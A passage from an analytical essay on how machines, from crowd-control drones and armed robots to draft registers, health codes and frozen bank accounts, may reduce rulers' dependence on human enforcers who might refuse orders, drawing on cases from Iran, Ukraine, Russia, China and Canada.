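Their 2011 book of the same name has a different figure. E-IR's review of it, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reports that defections increased the probability of success by 60 per cent. That would raise the same campaign's chance from 30 per cent to 48 per cent if the increase is relative, or to 90 per cent if it is in percentage points. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. These estimates also have the same problem as the endgame data, since soldiers are more willing to join a campaign that is about to win.

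Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful. According to figures from Chenoweth cited by Holmberg, their success rate rose from 21 per cent after 1945 to a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s, then fell to 34 per cent from 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline in success rates partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements. At their peaks, campaigns in the 1990s drew an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Movements have also relied more on street demonstrations than on strikes, organised through social media that governments can monitor, and tolerated more violence at their fringes. Peace Science Digest suggests that governments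 may also have become better at keeping their security forces from defecting. If so, the risk of refusal was already limiting governments less before machines replaced any enforcers. But smaller crowds would also produce fewer defections, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from success rates alone.

### Willing enforcers

The worst crimes of the twentieth century required many enforcers, and the governments responsible found them. Most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101, for example, became killers. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and ordinary civilians murdered more than half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days.

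Scattered refusals do little to stop such crimes. If one man in five refuses and the rest obey, the ruler can make up the loss by sending a quarter more men. Refusal may later spread through whole units, but by then the victims of a massacre may be dead.

Armies with no history of large-scale human rights abuses have still shot demonstrators when their governments called on them. Croissant and colleagues point to the Polish army in 1956 and the Chinese army in 1989. In Beijing, some soldiers reportedly fraternised with the crowds and General Xu refused to lead his army, but no whole unit joined the protesters.

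Conscription is also weaker protection than many protesters expect. Max Margulies and Emily Stranger describe in Good Authority an analysis of more than 36,000 protest days worldwide between 1997 and 2015. Governments sent conscript armies to protests more often than volunteer armies, and the conscript armies that responded were as likely as volunteer ones to use violent repression.

### Iran, January 2026

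Protests over Iran's economic crisis began on 28 December 2025, spread to all 31 provinces and turned into demands for new leaders. On the evening of 8 January, the government shut down the internet and telephone networks as millions took to the streets. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites credible reports that the killing escalated soon afterwards. The next day, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

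The forces on the streets included the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), police special forces, plainclothes agents and the Basij, a paramilitary organisation within the IRGC. Witnesses told the UN investigators they saw security forces fire rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns at crowds. A police commander said his men had used only non-lethal weapons, such as water cannons and paintball guns. By 11 to 13 January the protests were much smaller, according to *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*.

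Nobody knows how many people died. An Iranian state foundation gave a figure of 3,117, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a human rights news agency, confirmed 7,007 deaths in *The Crimson Winter* (2026), including 207 among military and government forces. It was still reviewing another 11,744 cases, which would bring the total to 18,751 if all were confirmed. Some estimates exceed 30,000, according to Salari's *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim* (2026). In September 2026 the UN mission concluded that the killings had occurred "on a massive scale in all provinces" and that many of the violations were crimes against humanity (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026)).

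Iran's security forces held together throughout the protests. Nakhoul (2026), in *Analysis-Why Iran's clerical regime still holds as protests rage*, saw no signs of fracture in the security elite as of 13 January. RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* found few credible signs of high-level defections and little evidence that the government had needed its elite IRGC units. Some individuals did refuse. According to a US State Department statement carried in Iran International's *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire* (2026), a young soldier, Javid Khales, was reportedly sentenced to death for refusing to shoot protesters.

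This is strong evidence that a ruler can kill thousands of people in a few days without losing his enforcers, but weaker evidence that any Iranian force would have obeyed. Margulies and Stranger note that the regime seemed hesitant to use its regular army against the protesters, although it sent soldiers to secure some locations. It relied more on forces whose members it had vetted and indoctrinated, and some online reports said it had also brought in militiamen from Iraq. Fear of refusal may therefore have affected which forces the regime used without preventing the killings.

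Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the US and Israeli air strikes that began on 28 February. His crackdown would count in the endgame data as one after which the leader was gone within a year, although foreign governments, rather than his own enforcers, removed him.

### Armies against elected governments

An army that can abandon a dictator can also overthrow a democracy. In 1960, South Korea's army declined to save President Syngman Rhee from student protests. He resigned, and a brief period of democracy followed. In 1961, General Park Chung-hee seized power in a coup and ruled until his assassination in 1979. If the army had always obeyed whoever was in office, Park could not have taken power, but Rhee might not have fallen either.

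Madagascar's army shifted its loyalty in 1991 and helped overthrow an elected government in 2009. New democracies in Argentina and the Philippines survived mutinies and attempted coups. Croissant and colleagues found that the military secured significant privileges during the transition in seven of the fourteen countries where it had shifted its loyalty. Of the six coups in their data, four led to a new dictatorship.

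Refusal and coups both depend on soldiers deciding for themselves whom to obey. A fair estimate of how much reliance on human enforcers has protected liberty therefore has to count against it the elected governments that armies have overthrown. One was Chile's, overthrown in 1973 and replaced by a military regime that killed or disappeared more than 3,000 people.

### Orders that rulers never give

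This evidence covers only crises that happened and orders that rulers gave. A ruler who expects his soldiers to refuse has a reason not to order a massacre, and historians cannot count the massacres that rulers decided not to order.

Suppose a ruler gains G from a successful crackdown and loses L if his soldiers refuse the order, which they will do with probability r. On average, he gains from giving the order only if (1 − r)G > rL, which means r must be below G/(G + L). If he would lose four times as much from a refusal as he would gain from a successful crackdown, he will give the order only when r is below 20 per cent.

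Imagine ten rulers in this position, whose soldiers would refuse with probabilities of 5 per cent, 15 per cent, 25 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent. Only the first two give the order. A historian who studied those two crackdowns would conclude that soldiers refuse about 10 per cent of the time, but the average for all ten armies is 50 per cent, and fear of refusal has prevented eight crackdowns. If the rulers had perfectly obedient machines, all ten would give the order.

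This argument is hard to test, because a lack of refusals could mean either that rulers are afraid to give bad orders or that soldiers will obey anything. Rulers' precautions are some evidence of fear. In 28 of the 40 endgames, the dictator had at least one agency that spied on the army or acted as a counterweight to it. But these precautions also show that a ruler who fears refusal may look for more reliable enforcers instead of sparing his opponents.

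A ruler who expects to fall anyway loses little by giving an order that soldiers may refuse, so he may give it even if r is high. Many of the dictators in the endgame data were in this position, so refusal was probably more common in their crises than in an ordinary crackdown. The data also provide little evidence of how much the fear of refusal restrained them in calmer years.

In formal models of repression, a ruler's dependence on his agents can restrain him. In *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018), the political scientist Scott Tyson argues that a threat of repression deters protesters only if they expect the ruler's agents to carry it out, and that the agents' willingness depends partly on whether they think the regime will survive.

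A harsher threat may then be less believable. Suppose an agent who beats protesters gains 1 if the regime survives and loses 3 if it falls. He will obey as long as the chance that it falls is below 25 per cent. If he is ordered to massacre them, and would still gain 1 if the regime survives but lose 9 if it falls, he will obey only when that chance is below 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, the ruler can rely on his agents for beatings but not for a massacre, and protesters who know this have less to fear.

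Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski reach a less hopeful result in *Preventive Repression* (2019), which models the security agencies that stop opponents from organising. The ruler's survival depends on how well the agency does this. Its agents can use that dependence to gain political influence and take some of the ruler's benefits from power, or they can make money through corruption that does not directly reduce those benefits. Both the ruler and the agency do better when corruption is impossible, because opportunities for it weaken the agents' incentive to protect him. In this model, the ruler's dependence makes him give up some of his gains to the secret police, but it does not help the people they watch.

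### How strong the check has been

Armed forces have threatened rulers far more often than peaceful crowds have. Croissant and colleagues cite a dataset in which 7 per cent of the autocrats who lost power between 1950 and 2012 fell to nonviolent mass protests and a third to coups by soldiers or other insiders. Most of those coups probably did little for the public, since plotters who oust a dictator tend to install another.

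The endgame data allow a rough upper estimate of how much loyalty shifts have helped democracy. If the whole difference in the rate of democratic transition between loyalty shifts and crackdowns were causal, the 15 loyalty shifts would have produced about eight additional transitions. That is a small number for almost seventy years, although the countries with loyalty shifts include Indonesia, the Philippines and South Korea. The estimate leaves out every crackdown that a ruler was afraid to order, and deterring those could be the larger effect.

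Armies seem much more likely to crack down when they choose their members by ethnic, religious, regional or family ties and have taken part in grave abuses. In the appendix by Croissant and colleagues, armies with both characteristics cracked down in nine of 13 episodes, and armies with neither did so in three of 11. The samples are small, but the pattern fits Syria and Libya in 2011, where each dictator had chosen forces with much to lose if he fell.

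Refusal has therefore limited rulers most when they needed an ordinary army to attack a large, peaceful crowd that the soldiers had no reason to hate. It has been a weak check when the victims were a despised minority or when the ruler had enough handpicked men to do the killing. Such men have usually been scarce, so a ruler might want machines that could do the same work.

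## What machines can do in policing and crowd control today

Machines can already do much of what police and soldiers do at a distance, but very little of what they do with their hands. Drones watch crowds, drop tear gas and kill people, yet no police force appears to have a robot that can handcuff someone who resists.

| Task | Machines in use | Usual control | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
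| Watch | Drones, fixed cameras | Remote-controlled or supervised | Respond to what the cameras show |
| Identify | Facial recognition | Supervised | Check the match and stop the person |
| Warn | Loudspeakers on drones and patrol robots | Remote-controlled or supervised | Decide what to do if people ignore the warning |
| Disperse | Tear-gas drones, gun turrets | Remote-controlled | Aim, fire and reload |
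| Search | Small drones, robot dogs | Remote-controlled | Frisk people, open drawers, collect evidence |
| Arrest | None | None | Everything |
| Detain | Cameras, electronic locks, ankle tags | Supervised | Move, feed, treat and restrain prisoners |
| Hold ground | Armed ground robots, in war | Remote-controlled | Steer, shoot, reload and repair |
| Kill | Armed drones and ground robots | Mostly remote-controlled | Choose the target, with a few exceptions |

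### Watching and identifying

In the United States, some police forces send a drone to an emergency call before officers get there. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first of these "drone as first responder" programmes in 2018. A pilot typically launches the drone and flies it remotely while officers on their way watch the video. CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology, estimates that 1,700 agencies use drones but that only several dozen have a first-responder programme.

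Many more agencies have cleared the main legal hurdle, which is getting a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA simplified its approval process in April 2025, and by February 2026 over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had the necessary waivers, according to records obtained by the digital rights group EFF. The size of the increase is unclear because DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA counted 976 waivers between 2018 and April 2025, while Police1 puts the number for 2018 to 2024 at just over 50. An agency with a waiver may never start a programme.

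These drones can locate an emergency, but officers still have to carry out the rescue. Police1 describes a case in which callers gave conflicting locations for a burning vehicle on a motorway. Chula Vista's drone quickly found it, and officers then discovered a person trapped inside, broke a window and pulled the person out.

Governments also fly drones over protests. In June 2025, US Customs and Border Protection flew Predator drones over Los Angeles during the demonstrations against immigration raids.

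Facial recognition can pick individuals out of a crowd. British police park vans with cameras in busy streets, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If it finds a match, it alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person and make any arrest themselves. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests, with ten false alerts.

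Russian police have used facial recognition against dissent. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro a week later, apparently using facial recognition cameras. Moscow has since expanded its camera network into a system called Sfera.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares Sfera, the British vans and four other AI systems. It finds that human oversight can become meaningless when the people using a system don't follow the rules for checking it. One of the systems is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to generate a list of suspected militants. The list reportedly reached some 37,000 names (Moffett, 2026, *Faster, not wiser*). Intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they often spent about twenty seconds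 on a name before authorising a strike.

Another of the six, China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, according to a leaked government bulletin. The authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps. The software made suspects easy to find, but it also created work for the state, which still needed police to collect them and guards to hold them.

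### Warning and dispersing

Machines can easily give warnings. During Shanghai's lockdown in April 2022, a drone flew past residents protesting from their balconies and played a message telling them to control their "soul's desire for freedom". Robot dogs carried loudspeakers through the streets. People could ignore these machines unless they expected police to follow up.

China's patrol robots mostly watch and warn. AnBot, which appeared at Shenzhen's airport in 2016, had a built-in electric prod. A spherical robot that began patrolling with police in Wenzhou in late 2024 can fire nets and tear gas, according to its developer. There seems to be no well-documented case of either robot using these weapons on a crowd.

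Humanoid robots are further from riot control. In February 2025 one walked through Shenzhen beside police officers, wearing a reflective vest and waving at pedestrians, but this was more a publicity event than a patrol. Later that year the robot maker UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply humanoids for border crossings in Guangxi. Their planned jobs included guiding travellers and doing inspections but did not include using force.

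Police and soldiers already use drones to drop tear gas on crowds. Israeli forces began using them against Palestinian protesters near Gaza's border fence in March 2018. Police in the Indian state of Haryana used them in February 2024 to stop farmers marching on Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to try to tangle the rotors. In 2022, Israel installed remote-controlled turrets above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the occupied West Bank. Software helps track targets, and a soldier decides whether to fire tear gas, stun grenades or sponge-tipped bullets. Residents told reporters that the turrets fired when young people came out to throw stones.

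These weapons let a few operators do work that once took a line of riot police, standing close enough to the crowd to be hit by stones and to hear what people shouted. They are less useful against people who refuse to leave. Gas drifts away, a small drone carries only a few canisters, and if protesters return or sit down with masks on, someone has to carry them away.

### Searching, arresting and detaining

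In March 2024, police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, sent a robot dog called Roscoe into a house where an armed man was hiding. The remote-controlled robot searched the upper floors and found him in the basement. He knocked it over and later shot it three times. Police then used tear gas and arrested him themselves. The robot spared officers a dangerous search, but it could not have frisked the man or gone through his papers.

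Machines have come closest to making arrests in the war in Ukraine. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives. When another robot approached the ruined dugout, the survivors held up a cardboard sign offering to surrender. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that aerial drones guided the two men to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody. The brigade said this was the first time Russian troops had surrendered to ground robots, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle was probably by three Russians near Lyman in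 January 2026.

In another case, Russian soldiers surrendered when they heard a machine gun, not knowing it was mounted on a robot. Ukrainian soldiers close behind led them away, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026).

These prisoners cooperated because they expected to die otherwise. A robot could take a protester prisoner the same way, by threatening to kill him unless he walked to a police station. If he refused, it could only kill him or let him go.

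Cameras and electronic locks let a few guards supervise many inmates, and ankle tags track people outside prison. But guards still have to break up fights, escort prisoners to court and take the sick to hospital. A prison run by machines alone would also need a way to deal with an inmate who blocked a door or smashed a camera.

### Holding ground

Ukraine has used armed ground robots more than any police force has, so its war gives the best evidence of how well these robots can control a place. In the summer of 2025, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun defended an important intersection for 45 days. Aerial drones watched for Russian soldiers, and an operator about ten kilometres away aimed and fired the gun, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The robot drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening,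 according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. The account comes from the army and the unit's commander, who both had reason to present the operation as a success.

Such operations are a small part of what the robots do. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Most delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. The article puts the number of assault missions in the dozens, although one company of the 3rd Assault Brigade had claimed more than 100 attacks by April, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks*.

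Nearly all of these robots are remote-controlled. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that their autonomous functions are mostly limited to specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. Operators can lose control of a robot if the enemy jams its radio link or shrapnel cuts its fibre-optic cable. Wheeled and tracked robots cannot cross much of the ground that infantry can. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions the robots failed to reach their destination four times out of five. Soldiers still have to clear trenches and buildings.

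Larger attacks without soldiers have begun, with mixed results. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots, but Axe thinks a later attempt might get through because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of them.

Ukraine turned to machines partly because it could not find enough willing soldiers. In January 2026 its defence minister said that about 200,000 troops were absent without leave and around two million men were evading mobilisation. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of the front, with drones, robots, mines and artillery providing much of the rest of the defence. A democracy under invasion has therefore already used machines to make up for people who would not serve, and a ruler facing reluctant police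 would want to do the same.

City streets would be easier for robots than battlefields in some ways, because they are paved and protesters rarely have jammers or explosive drones. But a crowd can surround a robot, cover its cameras or tip it over, and an operator could often stop people from doing so only by hurting someone. A government that shut down mobile networks during protests, as Iran did in January 2026, would also need a separate communications link to its robots.

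### Killing by remote control

American police first killed someone with a robot in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot and killed five police officers in Dallas during a march against police violence and held out for hours in a college building. After negotiations failed, police attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated the charge. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. The robot was ordinary police equipment, which suggests that a force can become able to kill remotely without buying a weapon designed for that purpose.

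Haiti has gone much further. Since March 2025, a government task force working with foreign contractors has flown explosive drones at gang members in the capital, Port-au-Prince, killing hundreds of people. One strike in September 2025 killed at least eight children. The drones let a weak government attack neighbourhoods its police could not safely enter, but it could not patrol the streets, investigate crimes or protect witnesses there. At the end of 2025, gangs still controlled most of the city.

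### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. In an investigation published on 24 August, The New York Times reported that no operator had chosen the drone's final target. Other outlets then summarised the investigation.

According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where an onboard computer was to pick the exact target. They think so because the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and because the group of about six that included the lethal one transmitted no radio signals. The drones also contained a small civilian Nvidia computer, which held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the system could recognise and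 attack.

Those objects reportedly included propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). So the software had not selected the three people who died, and their deaths are poor evidence that it could recognise and hunt a particular person.

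The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but it comes mainly from Ukraine. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine says Russia had already been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian forces had shot some down in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026).

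Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told reporters that the attack was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Moffett claims more broadly that it was the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians by anyone. Bondar's claim is safer because such weapons leave few traces and armies seldom disclose how they chose a target.

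Full autonomy is still rare, even in the war in Ukraine. Both sides commonly use machine vision to guide a drone during the last part of its flight, after an operator picks the target. Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody had reported any deaths from them by late August.

### Why arrest is harder than killing

An attack can succeed with one brief contact, and a ruler who does not care about bystanders can keep trying. Suppose a single-use drone has a 30 per cent chance of killing its target. If ten drones attack and their chances are independent, at least one will succeed about 97 per cent of the time.

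To make an arrest, a robot would have to reach the person, get hold of him, restrain him without serious injury, search him and take him to a cell. If it managed each of these five steps 80 per cent of the time, it would complete only about a third of its arrests. More robots might help, but people nearby could pull the prisoner free.

Arrest also requires finer control of force than an attack with an explosive drone. People struggle, fall, panic or stop breathing, and an officer holding someone can feel this and loosen his grip. An arrest robot would have to do the same with frail people and strong ones, on stairs and in crowds. If it misses its grip, it fails to make the arrest, whereas an explosive drone can kill even when it misses its target, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did when it killed three people.

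### Whether fear would be enough

A state that could only watch and kill could not do most of what police do. It could not question a suspect in a cell, seize documents, evict a tenant or bring a witness to court. Killing opponents also destroys information, because a dead organiser cannot name the other members of the network. A ruler who could punish curfew-breakers only by killing them would constantly have to choose between tolerating small acts of disobedience and killing people whose work and taxes the state needs.

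A ruler might survive without all those abilities if the machines frightened people enough that they policed themselves. Iran's forces killed thousands of people in January 2026, and within days the protests were much smaller. Those forces were human, but protesters would have at least as much reason to fear machines that never hesitated.

The ability to identify protesters could make the threat of killing them much stronger. If a ruler kills 100 people at random in a crowd of 100,000, each protester faces a risk of one in a thousand, which many may accept. If machines can find and kill the first 100 people to arrive, each of them faces near-certain death. Few would go first, so the crowd that might have given others courage would never form. No state has shown that it can do this reliably in a large city, but it would require only watching, identifying and killing people, which are the tasks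 machines are already most useful for.

In Ukraine's Kherson region, Russian operators across the Dnipro river have used small remote-controlled drones to chase pedestrians, cars and ambulances. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that the attacks were crimes against humanity, intended to spread terror, and that they had driven thousands of people from their homes. Fear of the drones emptied streets that Russian soldiers did not control, but it did not enable Russia to govern the people who stayed.

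Rulers usually want their own people to keep working. Fear of drones could end a demonstration by keeping everyone indoors, but it would do little against a strike, since strikers can stay at home. Killing striking dockworkers would not get the ships unloaded, so a ruler would want a milder punishment that did not require police to visit each striker.

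## Punishment through bank accounts, identity records and access systems

A government that controls things people need can punish them without sending anyone to find them. This method, called enforcement by denial, blocks a person's money, travel, work or services until they obey. A striking dockworker who stays at home still has to buy food, and in many countries he pays for it through a bank.

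People who carry out such penalties are enforcers too, though a bank employee who freezes an account may not think of herself as one. Software now does some of the work that once needed an official, leaving fewer people who could refuse.

### From a summons to a closed border

When Russia called up reservists for the war in Ukraine in 2022, a man could leave the country or ignore his summons, for which the maximum fine was 3,000 roubles. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026) describes how the government has since closed off both options, largely through an electronic draft register. The register holds men's addresses and employment, tax, medical and court records, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025).

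The table follows a man who does not respond to a summons.

| Step | What happens now | Who could once have blocked it | Who still could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find him | The register combines records from many agencies | Clerks who kept the local files | Staff who can edit the register |
| Summon him | The summons counts as delivered once it appears online | The person sent to hand it to him | The official who issues it |
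| Keep him in Russia | An exit ban begins automatically | Nobody, as there was no automatic ban | The officer at passport control |
| Penalise him | About 20 days after he misses the date, the system generates further restrictions | The official who had to impose a fine | Staff who can edit the register |
| Apply the penalty | Lenders and registrars turn him away, and he may not drive | Nobody, as these penalties did not exist | Staff at each institution, and traffic police |

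Russia's draft was easy to avoid when a summons had to be delivered in person, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). A man could refuse to open the door, or a sympathetic messenger could report that nobody was home. Under the digital system, a man can lose the right to leave Russia before he knows about the summons.

The automatic penalties took time to work. In Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025), the lawyer Artem Klyga said that most people with summonses could still leave the country, and a man under restrictions said he could still take out loans. By March 2026 the system was generating restrictions automatically, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia automatically bans men from leaving country after missing military enlistment summons*.

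In the second half of August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia contacted Idite Lesom, a group that helps Russians avoid military service. Fifty had got out and 23 had not (The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026)). Men who have trouble at the border are probably more likely to contact such a group, so the ban may stop a smaller share of all conscripts who try to leave. Leaving through Belarus is no longer a reliable way around the ban, because the two countries share a database of people barred from travel (Meduza's *Belarus says it bars Russian military draftees from crossing its border* (2026)).

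Idite Lesom also described a 24-year-old reservist who had answered his summons in November 2025, but the register listed him as absent. He learned of his exit ban only at passport control, where officers have little reason to believe a traveller over the record on their screen.

Other institutions have added their own restrictions. In November 2024 a Moscow university blocked the passes of out-of-town students of draft age who had not registered with a local enlistment office, according to IStories (2024). Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that some notaries wanted proof that a man had no pending summons before helping him appoint a representative.

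The register has also created a new way to refuse quietly. A cyberattack on its developer revealed that people with access could delete a man's record or cancel his summons without anyone noticing. A sympathetic administrator could protect a stranger this way, but officials could also protect their own sons.

### Five people and 1,317 bank customers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to enter public places or use transport. A red code meant the holder had to quarantine. In June 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province, who had been unable to withdraw their savings since April, planned to gather in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Many of them found their codes had turned red.

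China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that 1,317 customers received red codes, though only 446 of them had come to Henan. Some of the other 871 had only scanned a Zhengzhou venue code from home. Global Times reports that one man's code turned red after he scanned a picture of a railway station's code in a chat group.

Two city officials made the decision and had two other officials and a manager at a data company carry it out. That is five people in all, or about one for every 263 customers. There is no report that any of the three who carried it out objected. To get the same result with police, the city would have had to find and detain people in several provinces.

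Publicity checked these officials only after they had acted. Once the story made national news, codes began turning green again. Feng Xianbin, the more senior of the two who had made the decision, lost his posts. His deputy was demoted, and the other three received demerits. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* notes that the authorities never explained how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. A lawyer told the magazine that the penalties were party discipline, which left legal responsibility unsettled. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reports that some customers' codes turned red again within weeks.

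### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022, protesters against pandemic rules parked hundreds of vehicles in central Ottawa, and others blocked border crossings. The Canadian government declared an emergency on 14 February. Its *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) required banks, insurers, payment companies and crowdfunding platforms to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the banned protests, and to keep checking for such people among their customers. Companies could not be sued for complying, and they risked prosecution if they disobeyed.

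Jacques, a finance ministry official, testified that the banks froze about 280 accounts and other financial products, holding about C$8 million. The banks relied largely on names from the federal police, the RCMP. CP24's *Deputy finance minister says protests came at delicate time for Canada's economy* reports that 240 of the accounts belonged to 57 people. The banks had unfrozen everything by 24 February.

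Bank staff had some room to refuse. According to True North, Jacques agreed at a public inquiry that the banks vetted the names and used discretion. But the banks had little guidance, and the RCMP told them to "leverage the news" to identify other protesters. The order gave customers no way to challenge a bank's decision.

Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the freezes probably had some effect on the size of the protests before police moved in. He also thought the government had applied them too broadly. Some people with joint accounts struggled to pay for prescriptions, rdnewsNOW reports.

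In January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld a ruling that the government had no legal authority to declare the emergency. The court held that the freezes did not breach the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, because that protection covers privacy and not the enjoyment of property. It also held that requiring banks to give customers' financial information to the police without a warrant did breach the protection.

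The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, with written arguments due into May 2027 (Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026)). The government argues that the lower courts judged it with hindsight (CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026)). Whatever the court decides, any effect the freezes were going to have came within ten days.

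### China's defaulters and the single score that does not exist

In China, "social credit" is a loose name for many separate blacklists and records, and much of it concerns whether companies follow regulations. Many people believe that the government also gives every citizen a score, which falls when they misbehave and determines what they may do, but no such national score exists. Even Sania and colleagues describe social credit as a system for "behavioral scoring". Some cities have tried scoring residents, mostly with small rewards, and the best-known commercial score, Sesame Credit, belongs to a private company.

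The harshest well-documented penalties come from a list of court defaulters, which China's Supreme People's Court created in 2013. If someone loses a lawsuit and can pay but refuses to, a judge can put them on the list. Airlines and railways require an identity number to sell a ticket, so their software can block listed people from buying flights or seats on fast trains. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets. They said that about 3.5 million defaulters had met their obligations under this pressure, though some might have paid anyway.

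Most of these people owed money, but courts can also use the list to punish speech. In 2017, the investigative journalist Liu Hu discovered that he could not buy a plane ticket. A court had put him on the list after he lost a defamation case over his reporting.

A ruler can therefore stop people travelling with just a list of identity numbers, as long as ticket sellers check it, and doesn't need a score for every citizen. In the defaulter system, the judge is best placed to refuse, because no one has to look at the case again after the judge's decision.

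### When people ignore the penalty

From April 2023, Iranian police used cameras to spot women in cars who were breaking the law requiring them to cover their hair, and texted warnings to the cars' owners. Owners who ignored the warnings could lose the use of their cars. Police later added an app, Nazer, that let approved members of the public report a car's number plate. The authorities also closed cafés and shops that served women with uncovered hair, which gave business owners a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

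In June 2023, Iranian police said that in two months they had sent nearly a million warnings and more than 133,000 orders not to use a car for a set period. They had also seized 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 warnings, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. The text messages cost almost nothing to send, but somebody has to take the car away if the owner keeps driving it.

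The campaign did not restore obedience. The government shelved a harsher hijab law in December 2024, and by late 2025 many women in Tehran were going out with their hair uncovered. Leaders may have held back because they feared another uprising like the one in 2022. If so, the machines could have identified far more women than the government dared to punish.

In Henan, red codes delayed the bank customers' protest but did not end it. On 10 July 2022 about a thousand people gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, and men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away. The authorities soon began repaying the smaller depositors.

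Canada's police also had to remove protesters from Ottawa in person, and made nearly 200 arrests. The account freezes had not cut off all the protesters' money. A volunteer had given truckers envelopes that each contained access to bitcoin reportedly worth about C$8,000. Banks could not freeze the bitcoin because they did not hold it.

In October 2026, Russian officers were still seizing young men in the Moscow metro, in public service centres and on the street, according to The Moscow Times' *В Москве начались облавы на призывников для «экспресс-отправки» в армию* (2026). Relatives of one man said he had a medical exemption because of a metal plate in his leg.

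### Whether denial can replace force

Cutting off people's access to money or services appeals to a ruler because it needs few enforcers and leaves no bodies to turn the public against him. He can also restore access when a person obeys, which gives people a reason to give in.

The people who impose this kind of punishment rarely seem to refuse. Each does a small part of the work, usually far from the person it affects, much like Milgram's volunteers who read the questions while someone else gave the shocks. None of the five cases includes a well-documented refusal by a bank, an airline or a data company, although quiet refusals might have left no record. In Ottawa, towing companies did refuse. Their drivers would have had to haul trucks away in front of the protesters, but the companies also had a commercial reason, since truckers were their customers.

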